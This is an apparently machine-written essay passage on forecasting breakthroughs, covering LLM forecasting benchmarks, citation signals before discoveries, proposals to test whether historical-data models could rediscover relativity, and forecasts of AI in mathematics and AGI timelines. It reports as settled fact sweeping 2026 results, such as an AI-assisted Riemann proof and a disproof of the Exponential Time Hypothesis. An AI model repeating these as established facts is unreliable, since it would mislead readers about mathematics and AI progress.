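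No model was right more than 53% of the time about whether an advance would happen, but the design of the questions may partly explain the low scores. Wu and colleagues created the cases where the answer was no by altering details of real results. In the altered version of the opioid result, the compound would not improve pain relief. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances published before its training data ended, where it could in principle have relied on memory. The low scores may therefore mainly show that the models confuse similar claims. They are weak evidence about the models' ability to forecast a broad goal, such as landing on the Moon.

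The models' predicted dates for advances were also too late, by a median of between four months and just over two years. Part of this error comes from selection, as it does with the famous dismissals of flight and atomic energy. The test included only advances that had happened by March 2026, so it left out goals that scientists have still not reached, for which the models' dates might have been too early.

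Asking about events that haven't happened yet avoids this problem. In April 2026 the best AI agents scored 79.6% on a test of computer use, and Wu and colleagues asked the models when the top score would reach 83%. All of them predicted a date after May, when Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score. This is only one question, but human forecasters have also underestimated AI progress.

People did better than GPT-4o on a sample of 100 advances in AI when both worked from the same documents, all from before the results came out. The people were right on 73% of the yes-or-no questions, compared with 53% for GPT-4o, and chose the right approach 67% of the time, compared with 40%. However, they answered after many of the results were public and may have half-remembered some, despite instructions to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also an old model by then. The comparison suggests that the documents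 contained useful clues, but not that people would beat the best AI.

Wu and colleagues found that letting GPT-5.4 search the literature from before its cut-off helped only slightly, raising its score for dates by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they let it search everything, including reports of the advance itself, the score rose by another 0.44.

### Writing next year's papers

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) set a task closer to forecasting a paper's content. The team, led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), collected 98,000 AI papers. They gave models the few earlier papers that had most influenced a later one and asked the models to write the later paper's title and abstract. An AI judge then scored each generated abstract from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the real one.

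GPT-5 averaged a similarity score of 5.6, or 5.9 when it could also search the older literature. But one of the influential earlier papers, chosen at random and submitted unchanged, would have averaged 4.3, so most of the similarity came from the material GPT-5 started with.

Some attempts were much better. A September 2025 paper showed that a language model's internal activity contains a pattern indicating whether a question can be answered from the text provided. GPT-5, using only literature from before October 2024, described nearly the same idea and scored 9. It forecast the content correctly, but the forecast was modest because earlier papers had found a similar pattern for true and false statements.

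It also had a large hint, because the human authors had already chosen which papers to combine. Giving someone in 1910 Riemann's work on curved spaces and Le Verrier's on Mercury, and asking what might build on both, would have revealed much of general relativity's central idea. When the models had to predict which papers a team would build on, only about 7% of their top choices were right.

Ajith and colleagues also simulated a whole year of AI research, using models to choose the teams and influences and write the abstracts. The simulated papers were less varied than the real ones. They also became less novel over the year because they increasingly resembled earlier simulated papers. A forecaster who always predicts the most expected next step may be right fairly often and still miss the papers that change a field's direction.

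### Bursts of papers before a breakthrough

A research funder may only need to know which field is about to produce something important. Davis, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research*, found a sign of this in how scientists cite each other.

The researchers linked two biomedical papers when later papers cited both. Groups of closely linked papers formed topics, about 50,000 across some 17 million papers. The team then rebuilt this map of topics for each year from 1981 to 2017, using only the papers that existed at the time, and traced the history of 21 discoveries that later won major prizes. Before each discovery, scientists published a burst of papers, many of which quickly became influential, and brought in work from other topics. According to *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?* (Townson, 2026), the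 best single indicator was the percentage of papers in a topic that were new. The signal appeared an average of five years before the discovery, and sometimes as many as twelve.

The team then looked for the same signal in other topics. In *Making Our Own Luck*, team member Willis reports that they found 18 signals between 1994 and 1997, and that 17 led to a breakthrough. Townson spreads the 18 signals over two periods, 1994–97 and 2014–17, and counts two topics that have won no major award, of which only one is a known false alarm. Willis also gives a rate of four or five signals a year, which fits 18 signals in four years better than in eight.

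The false alarm was the development of the painkillers Vioxx and Celebrex, which doctors welcomed around 2000. Researchers later found that Vioxx could cause serious heart problems, and its maker withdrew it. Willis points out that anyone who relied on expert opinion at the time would have made the same mistake.

Seventeen out of 18 is impressive with 50,000 topics to choose from, but the team decided afterwards what counted as a breakthrough. It counted questionnaires that measure the quality of life of people with HIV, although it found no significant recognition for their developers. The figure also doesn't show how many breakthroughs had no signal beforehand.

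Sometimes the signal came after the discovery. Jeffrey Friedman's group identified the gene for leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, in 1994, and three papers in 1995 showed what the hormone does. The signal appeared in the data for 1996, long before Friedman won a Lasker Award in 2010, but it reflected other scientists rushing to work on something he had already found.

Willis attributes the signal to scientists moving into a topic because they think it is promising. The method therefore collects expert judgements, much as a prediction market does, from people who have staked their careers on them. It identifies a topic but not what anyone will discover there. It also depends on many scientists moving into the same topic, so Szilard's secret patent on the chain reaction would have left no trace in the citations.

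A better test would record the signals before anyone knows the outcomes. Willis proposes randomly choosing half of the roughly 30 topics that gave a signal between 2018 and 2023, funding them generously for ten years, and comparing them with the other half. This would also show whether funders can make breakthroughs come sooner. But if grants came to depend on the signal, scientists would have a reason to manufacture it.

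Forecasters can predict further in advance when the goal is an approved drug, because approval comes many years after the research behind it. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* used similar patterns to identify topics that would produce drugs. Its abstract reports that the method identified in advance 80% of the drugs it was meant to find, and 65% at least eight years before approval.

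Similar signals in AI research have been harder to use. In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) studied how the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older recurrent network. They used a language model to judge from each abstract whether the paper relied on recurrent networks. Their signal appeared in early 2016, five quarters before the Transformer paper, but only because the share of papers relying on recurrent networks had risen unusually high, to a peak of 61%. Someone who saw that in 2016 could easily have concluded that recurrent networks would remain dominant. For a similar change in computer vision, the method produced a signal at about the same time as the breakthrough.

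### Asking for relativity

Researchers need a forecaster who has never heard of relativity to test whether anyone could have foreseen it. *The Einstein Test* (2025) proposes training an AI on all the information available before special relativity appeared in 1905, then asking it to explain phenomena such as the behaviour of light. The AI would pass if its ideas were formally equivalent to Einstein's or included them. A committee would check the training, and the questions could contain no hints. Hassabis's harder version uses a cut-off of 1911 and makes general relativity the goal.

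Researchers can't test forecasting simply by disguising a past discovery, because a modern AI may still recognise it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model from OpenAI had to identify which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the known facts in each of five cases, three of them from the history of science. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names, but only about 50% of the time, the same as guessing, when the researchers replaced every name. The one exception was relativity, which the model still got right every time because it recognised the factor 1/√(1 − v²) from its algebra.

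The alternative is to train a new model only on old text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, which was trained on books published between 1880 and 1914 at a cost of about $1,440. It imitated the style of the period much better than a modern model did, but its output often made little sense, as in a passage on photography that said the exposure "must not exceed one second at least."

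GPT-1914 is a small model trained on 26.5 billion tokens. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 500 times as many. Larger historical models followed in 2026. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) cites one called talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), about 17 times as many as GPT-1914. Its training data ends in 1930, too late to test whether it could predict relativity, but researchers could ask it about the neutron, which was discovered in 1932. Models like these might fail the Einstein Test simply because they reason badly, so their failure would be weak evidence that relativity was unforeseeable.

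Success would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge can leak into the model. A library may misdate a book, or a reprint may include a modern preface. Developers also usually train a model further on examples to teach it to answer questions, and those examples may pass on modern ideas if modern people or AI systems write them.

Examiners can also leak knowledge through their choice of questions. Poincaré listed about half a dozen threats to the principles of physics in 1904, so an examiner who asks only about the ether tells the AI which one to work on. A fairer test would include puzzles with ordinary solutions. An AI that answered every puzzle with a new theory of space and time would do well on Mercury's orbit but be wrong about Uranus, whose odd motion was caused by Neptune, which had not yet been discovered. The examiners would also have to limit the number of attempts. If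 an AI produced a thousand theories and the examiners picked the one that matched Einstein's, they would be using their knowledge of the answer to make a choice that physicists in 1905 had to make without it.

If an AI passed without any of this help, it would have discovered relativity, which goes beyond forecasting it, and shown that the evidence available in 1904 was enough. This would not mean that anyone in 1900 could have predicted when a human physicist would make the discovery. But researchers could repeat the test with earlier cut-offs. If the AI succeeded in 5% of its attempts with a cut-off of 1904 and in none with a cut-off of 1890, they would have a rough measure of how much more achievable the discovery had become, which historians have had to judge from a single run of events.

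*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions Machina Mirabilis, a recent attempt at the 1911 version. The paper also considers what it would mean if AI systems could rediscover old theories but not find comparable new ones. The remaining theories might be too complicated or too hard to test, but undetected leakage would produce the same pattern. The paper suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws, which would help separate the two explanations because no book describes those laws.

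## Forecasts of AI in mathematics and what happened

Later knowledge can't influence a forecast published before the event. Between 2022 and 2026, people published many forecasts of what AI would achieve in mathematics, and most of the goals were clear enough that nobody disputes whether AI reached them. Most forecasters expected AI's achievements to come later than they did, some by a year or two and others by decades.

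### Medals and test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked for forecasts of AI's chances of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and of AI's scores on three tests. The tests were MATH, which consists of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; and QuALITY, which asks questions about long passages. The institute has published how much probability each group of forecasters gave to the actual outcomes.

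| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold standard by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so misjudging that pace could by itself have caused every miss.

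The experts did better on AI, but perhaps only because they expected faster progress in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' median forecast was 60 times the amount captured, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate only if the field moves quickly.

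Few mathematicians had expected AI to do so well at math olympiads so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so a gold medal did not show that AI could do research.

Epoch AI built a much harder test, FrontierMath, whose most difficult problems form Tier 4. In the 2025 surveys of the LEAP panel, 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Saturation meant that AI could solve, on its own, a typical problem that might take a doctoral student several days. Early in 2026, the best score on Tier 4 was 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That September, more than four years before the end of the forecast period, a newer model scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

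Forecasters who had seen most of that progress were still too cautious. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the top score would reach 90% by the end of the year. They bet mostly on a score between 50% and 80%. Their caution was partly excusable because the test was faulty. In June, Epoch AI announced that an audit had found errors in 42% of the original problems, and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) explains that scores rose once Epoch AI had corrected them. Under the market's rules, however, an updated version of similar difficulty would count, so traders could have allowed for one.

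### What people expected of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which takes in one number and returns another. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the inputs for which it returns zero determine how far the number of primes differs from a smooth estimate. These inputs are points on a plane, and Riemann hypothesized that, apart from a well-understood set, they all lie on one vertical line, at ½.

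If so, the number of primes below x differs from the estimate by at most about √x, ignoring smaller factors. A zero at ¾ would allow errors of about x^¾. When x is 10²⁰, these two error sizes are about ten billion and a million billion.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released his and Claude's proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent specialists confirmed the next day that it was correct.

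After the announcement, Zvi and the mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, collected earlier forecasts. Others come from Manifold, where people trade with play money, and from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. On Metaculus, a user called isinlor (2020) asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*. By November 2025, 230 people had answered, and their combined forecast was 38%. A smaller group had also estimated dates for the individual problems.

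| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Matt Schwartz, betting against Daniel Litt | Riemann proof by the end of 2026, at even odds |
| Early 2025 | Demis Hassabis | His company may be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem |
| 2025 | LEAP experts (median) | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem: 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
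| November 2025 | 21 Metaculus users | Riemann solved in December 2059 |
| February 2026 | 16 Manifold traders | 25% chance of a Riemann proof by 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Riemann solved in the 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | Riemann solved "maybe 2050" |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | Riemann solved in 2035 |

The February figure comes from Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* Traders rightly considered a collaboration between people and AI the most likely route, giving it 20%, compared with 3% for AI alone and about 2% for people alone. In April, traders in Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* put the chance at 3%, though that question covered only OpenAI.

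Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and one of the best known in the world, made his forecast 35 days before the proof, but reports of it differ. Zvi quotes him as saying "maybe 2050", while The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that he expected no solution before 2050. The first could be a guess at the middle of a wide range, but the second nearly rules out a proof for 24 years. In both accounts, he thought the problem needed something beyond current AI. The newspaper adds that he expected it to need a new kind of mathematics and thought AI companies were probably already using everything they had to try to solve it.

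The least accurate forecast came from Claude itself. Zvi describes an exchange in which the model gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Even Metaculus's date of 2035 implies a higher figure. If a proof has an even chance of coming within nine years, and the chance is the same every day, the chance within 40 days is

1 − 0.5^(40/3285) ≈ 0.8%,

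about 17 times Claude's figure. The rule based only on the problem's age gives 0.07%, so Claude had in effect treated 2026 as an ordinary year. It also failed to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed, which Zvi thinks was its biggest mistake.

### The warnings

Forecasters had several signs in 2026 that AI was getting closer to solving the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had made a major advance on the distribution of prime numbers. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may have been true of the published mathematics, but the tools for solving it were improving quickly, which readers could easily have missed.

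On 8 September, OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid in three dimensions can break down. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, which a person working 2,000 hours a year would take 440 years to match. An agent's hour may not be equivalent to a person's, but the effort showed that a company could put an enormous amount of work into one problem in less than four days.

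Some people changed their forecasts after Navier–Stokes. Andrei Sobolevsky, a mathematician in Moscow, wrote in RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»* that he expected most or all of the remaining five problems to be solved within five to ten years. He warned that this was little better than a guess, and said he would be glad to be wrong if all five were solved by New Year.

The clearest warning came on 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical results. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros all lie to the left of some vertical line short of 1. It therefore limits the error in estimates of the number of primes to a power of x smaller than x itself, though not necessarily to √x. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that he had never thought he would see even this proved in his lifetime. Alpöge's timeline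 of his work on the full hypothesis begins with another OpenAI announcement that day, about a method related to one mathematicians had used on a simpler version of the problem. It ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general hypothesis.

Part of what led to the proof became public only 45 days before Alpöge announced it. Tao made his remark ten days into that period, so his forecast is harder to defend than one made in the spring.

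Even a forecaster who took the warning seriously would have given a low probability for so short a period. If in October they had put the chance of a proof within a year at 20%, far above what most people expected, that would have implied only a 2.4% chance in the next 40 days, assuming a constant rate. Missing the month is therefore understandable, but most forecasters who gave dates named the wrong decade.

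### How good are the excuses?

Zvi partly defends Metaculus on the grounds that many of its users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the pooled date was probably later than it would have been if they had all been asked again. The pooled date moved from the 2040s to 2035 between July and November, which suggests that some users were revising their forecasts. But Zvi doubts that a new poll would have come anywhere near 2026, and this defence doesn't apply to Tao's remark, which was recent.

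The LEAP panel's forecast is easier to defend, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait meant that only a solution published by the end of 2028 could count by 2030. If the experts' 20% was spread evenly over the roughly three and a half years between the survey and the end of 2028, it implied about a 7% chance that a solution would be published by September 2026. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Events with a 7% or 10% chance happen fairly often, so neither forecast was absurd, but both look low because two of the problems were solved within eleven weeks.

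LEAP's question could resolve "no" if the institute decides that work done with AI doesn't qualify. Forecasters who gave low odds would then score well for a reason that has little to do with AI's ability. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided.

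Some of the other forecasts came from very few people. The Metaculus date of 2059 came from 21 users, and the Manifold estimate for 2028 came from 16 traders, who had little to gain by being right. The Manifold market also required a proof to pass peer review and appear in a prestigious journal, which lowered the odds. These forecasts are weak evidence of what a large, well-paid panel would have said, but they were wrong in the same direction as nearly all the others.

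Häggström considers another defence, that the problem may have been easier than people thought. Even so, misjudging its difficulty would still have been a mistake by the forecasters. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares replied that if people could be wrong about the difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis, they could also be wrong about how hard it is to find much more efficient AI algorithms.

Another attempt at a proof gives some independent evidence about the difficulty. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a proof without AI, in a manuscript of more than 900 pages. Masullo considers it far from ready. If it is correct, people were also closer to a proof than almost anyone thought, and this will be another multiple discovery.

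### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters have also expected too much from AI in mathematics. In their 1957 talk, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. They were wrong by decades, as they were about chess.

Two more recent optimists, Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, made forecasts that were much closer than most. They founded the AI mathematics company Harmonic and gave their dates on a podcast quoted in *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem*. They settled on 2024 for winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was a year too early. They suggested 2026 for Navier–Stokes, which was right, and 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis, which was three years too late.

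In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. It had not done so by then, and still failed at many things that ordinary people do easily. Anyone who believed every optimistic statement by the head of an AI company would have been wrong about 2025, but roughly right about mathematics in 2026.

### Better forecasters or luckier ones?

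Somebody nearly always turns out to have predicted a surprising event, so one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill. In July 2026 a social media user called Myk wrote a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is resolved on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean specialists certified the proof. But the story goes on to describe the refutation of theorems that Gödel proved in 1931, and then the discovery that scale is a dimension of space. Myk was evidently writing fiction that happened to get one date right.

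Matt Schwartz won $200 from Daniel Litt by betting that there would be a proof by the end of 2026. At even odds, the bet favored Schwartz only if the chance of a proof was above 50%, and hardly any public evidence in December 2024 supported a chance that high. If Litt thought the chance was 5%, he was right to accept, because his expected gain was $180. Even if that estimate was correct, he would lose such a bet one time in twenty.

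Hassabis's remark is more impressive because he specified an achievement and a rough date. A year and a half from early 2025 was mid-2026, and OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, the problem he reportedly meant, that September. He was therefore more accurate about the field than about his own company's work, which he knew best.

If the institute recognises one of the AI-assisted solutions in time, Dan Mayland's 40% forecast for 2030 will have a Brier score of 0.36, compared with 0.64 for the panel's median of about 20%. Mayland relied heavily on Hassabis's remark, so in that case a better forecast, though still below even odds, was possible in 2025 from public information for someone willing to trust a source with a stake in the outcome.

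Tao has made enough public forecasts for a rough comparison with what happened. AI Beat's *the 2026 prediction* (2026) recounts his 2023 prediction that AI of 2026, used properly, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. In December 2025 he told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that AI would soon sweep through the literature and thousands of conjectures would suddenly be solved, including a few famous ones. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 looked much like that, though it contained hundreds of results rather than thousands. In March 2026, in *Terence Tao*, he discussed with Patel his view that partnerships between people and AI would dominate mathematics for a lot longer. Alpöge's work with Claude was such a partnership.

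He predicted well how AI would spread through mathematics but was badly wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, the field's most famous problem. He may have forecast the spread of AI by extrapolating from what he had seen each year's models do, whereas for the Riemann hypothesis he judged how far existing ideas were from a proof, as Hilbert had done with 2^√2.

Forecasts by AI systems show a similar gap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as those in Metaculus's tournaments, and that general models like Claude are about six months behind. It adds that researchers still need to find out how quickly this skill declines on unusual questions. Claude's 0.05% is only one answer, but it suggests that a good record on elections and prices may not carry over to a breakthrough with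 no close precedent.

### Right about the answer, wrong about the date

People were much better at predicting what the answer would be. In December 2024, 63 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* gave the hypothesis a 92% chance of turning out to be true if somebody settled it by 2100. They had good evidence for this, such as the computer check Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian published in 2021, which found trillions of zeros all on Riemann's line, but the evidence didn't show how close anyone was to a proof.

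Mathematicians were less successful at predicting the speed of matrix multiplication. A matrix is a square grid of numbers, and the method taught in school takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n grids. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and by 2024 others had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. It cannot be less than 2, because a computer must write down the n² entries of the answer. Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower one. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 grids therefore takes about a billion operations, compared with a hundred million if the exponent were 2.

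The Exponential Time Hypothesis was also widely believed. It concerns how long it takes to determine whether any combination of answers makes a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables true. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis says that every method needs at least about cⁿ steps on the hardest formulas, for some fixed c above 1. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and then Anthropic announced in October that their models had disproved it.

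The three beliefs were based on different kinds of evidence. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about every zero, and people had checked trillions of them. The main evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which rules out a faster method, was that many capable people had failed to find one. In the matrix case, people assumed that somebody would eventually find a method, but it turned out not to exist. Three cases are too few to establish a base rate, but they are a reason to check what evidence supports a consensus before using it in a forecast.

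Many mathematicians also expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need a new theory, which was one reason Tao thought a proof was so far off. They may still be right. Keating thinks the proof uses completely different ingredients from the quasi-Riemann result, while James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough. Alpöge chose not to publish Claude's explanation in ordinary mathematical language, which runs to more than 250,000 pages. If the proof does contain a new theory, Tao was right that the problem needed one and wrong only in thinking that AI could not supply it soon.

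### The rush to P versus NP

After the Riemann proof, attention turned to P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Zvi quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed that the odds of a resolution before 2028 on real-money prediction markets had risen from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. The rule based on the problem's age gives about 2% for the same period.

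A move from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. To justify that from the Riemann proof alone, traders had to think the proof was 19 times as likely if somebody settles P versus NP by the end of 2027 as if nobody does. This is possible, because the proof was a surprise in either case. For example, they might have put the chance of a Riemann proof by November 2026 at 38% in the first case and 2% in the second. But they already knew about Navier–Stokes and the October results, which should have moved the price earlier. Zvi thinks that 5% had been too low and that the jump was an overreaction.

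The prices were also hard to reconcile. Traders gave a 16% chance that somebody would settle the problem, with the proof verified, in the 37 days left of 2026, and a 50% chance of a resolution before 2028. If the 16% rate had continued through 2027, the chance of a resolution before 2028 would have been about 85%. A constant rate that gives 50% over the whole period implies only about 6% for the first 37 days. To justify both prices, traders would have needed a reason to expect progress to slow down after New Year, but most of them were presumably buying because they thought it was speeding up. The short-term price was therefore harder to defend, and Zvi also considered it too high.

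Since 1975, complexity theorists have proved that several broad families of methods cannot settle P versus NP, so a solver has to find an argument that avoids all of them. No comparable results stood in the way of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that experts' beliefs in this area can be wrong. In response, the MIT complexity theorist Ryan Williams suggested that computer scientists put "a little more weight" on the possibility that P equals NP.

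He had reason to recommend only a small change. A method that took 2^√n steps for a formula with n variables would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it would still need about 10³⁰ steps for a formula with 10,000 variables. Showing that P equals NP would require a method whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

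## What follows for confident claims about future AI

Ryan Williams asked computer scientists to change their views on P versus NP only slightly. Claims about AGI are often much bolder. Some people expect it within two or three years, others see almost no chance of it before 2032, and others say it requires a conceptual breakthrough.

### What people have claimed

In November 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AGI within five years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, extrapolated from recent progress and expected it in 2026 or 2027, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman claims AGI will whoosh by in 5 years*. Elon Musk said the same year that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come "next year, within two years", according to NDTV's *AI Surpassing Humans Debate Heats Up As Google AI Boss Tightens Timeline*. In December 2025 he told staff at xAI, his AI company,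 that its models might surpass human intelligence in 2026. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Pushes AGI Goal Forward, Says xAI Could Surpass Human Intelligence* reports that he had earlier given xAI's next model a 10% chance of reaching AGI.

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027, and soon far exceed human abilities. The group has since changed its dates several times. By January 2026 it expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's own median for that stage from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast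 that an AI better at AI research than the best human teams would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

In October 2025 Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of such forecasts, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the chance of AGI within seven years was well under 0.1%, comparing it to Green Party candidate Jill Stein's chance of winning the 2024 American presidential election. In Bouchard's view, AI did well on tests mainly by memorising and did badly at practical work, and developers were running out of data to train it on. Bouchard thought that somebody would eventually find a better approach than today's language models, but that nobody would get from the first idea to a working AGI in seven years.

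David Deutsch doesn't doubt that AGI is possible, because he regards all thinking as a form of computation. But his *Beyond Reward and Punishment* argues that today's methods lead away from it. Programmers have improved chess programs by narrowing their focus ever further to moves likely to lead to checkmate, while an AGI would have to be able to stop caring about checkmate or invent a different game. He concludes that the technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped". Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of one of his talks, lists his main points: AGI is inevitable but very hard, there is no sign that it is imminent, and progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast about Deutsch's ideas, has used them in a long series of videos criticising *AI 2027*.

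### How far apart the forecasts are

The table includes two pooled forecasts, one from the LEAP panel and the other from nearly 2,000 Metaculus responses reported in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Yarrow Bouchard | AI that learns as efficiently and works as reliably as people | Under 0.1% by October 2032 |
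| February 2026 | Metaculus | AI that meets four set conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | AI that outperforms most professionals in every desk occupation | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| October 2026 | Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

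Some of the spread comes from different definitions. Bouchard's definition of AGI requires it to learn from a single example whenever a person can, so an AI that did every office job after reading most of the internet might not qualify. But Bouchard thinks that no lesser system could plausibly automate all human labour, so the first and last rows still conflict.

The LEAP experts' forecasts for the next few years are much closer to Bouchard's than to the company heads'. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. The median date for AGI is 2047 among the superforecasters and 2050 among the experts.

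There are two reasons to treat the panel's dates with caution. The survey closed in May 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem or proved the Riemann hypothesis. The panel has also underestimated short-term progress. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the gap between 14% and 33% was about three problems. In spring 2026 the experts expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

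Surveys of AI researchers show even wider disagreement. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of researchers who had presented at two major conferences in 2015, one group gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When the question was about every occupation instead, the answer was 121 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the researchers can't have had a settled view of the future.

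Survey results also depend on who answers. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* noted that people who lead work on AI safety are more worried than other experts, and probably expect AGI sooner, because such views drew them to the field. The same is likely true of people who choose to run AI companies.

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Bouchard cites a similar figure as a reason to doubt that AGI is near. But companies also improve their methods, and Anthropic's founders credit better algorithms with many of the recent gains. A researcher could therefore agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2030.

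### Unpredictability cuts both ways

Deutsch's followers often argue that predictions of AGI are worthless because AGI needs a discovery and nobody can predict discoveries. One of them, who used to believe AI was dangerous, wrote in an essay on the same forum that forecasting the growth of knowledge is impossible in principle. In the same essay, the writer predicted that AI would not cause long-term unemployment, that AGI would not take people by surprise, and that AI would not become creative without a breakthrough in understanding minds.

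The first two of these are forecasts about the growth of knowledge. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had, then "no AGI by 2032" means nobody will have that idea and build a system from it by 2032. Nobody can know this without knowing what the idea is. The argument therefore counts against Bouchard's 0.1% as much as against Musk's "next year". Bouchard cited Deutsch's point that knowing a future discovery amounts to making it, but used it only against people who expect AGI soon.

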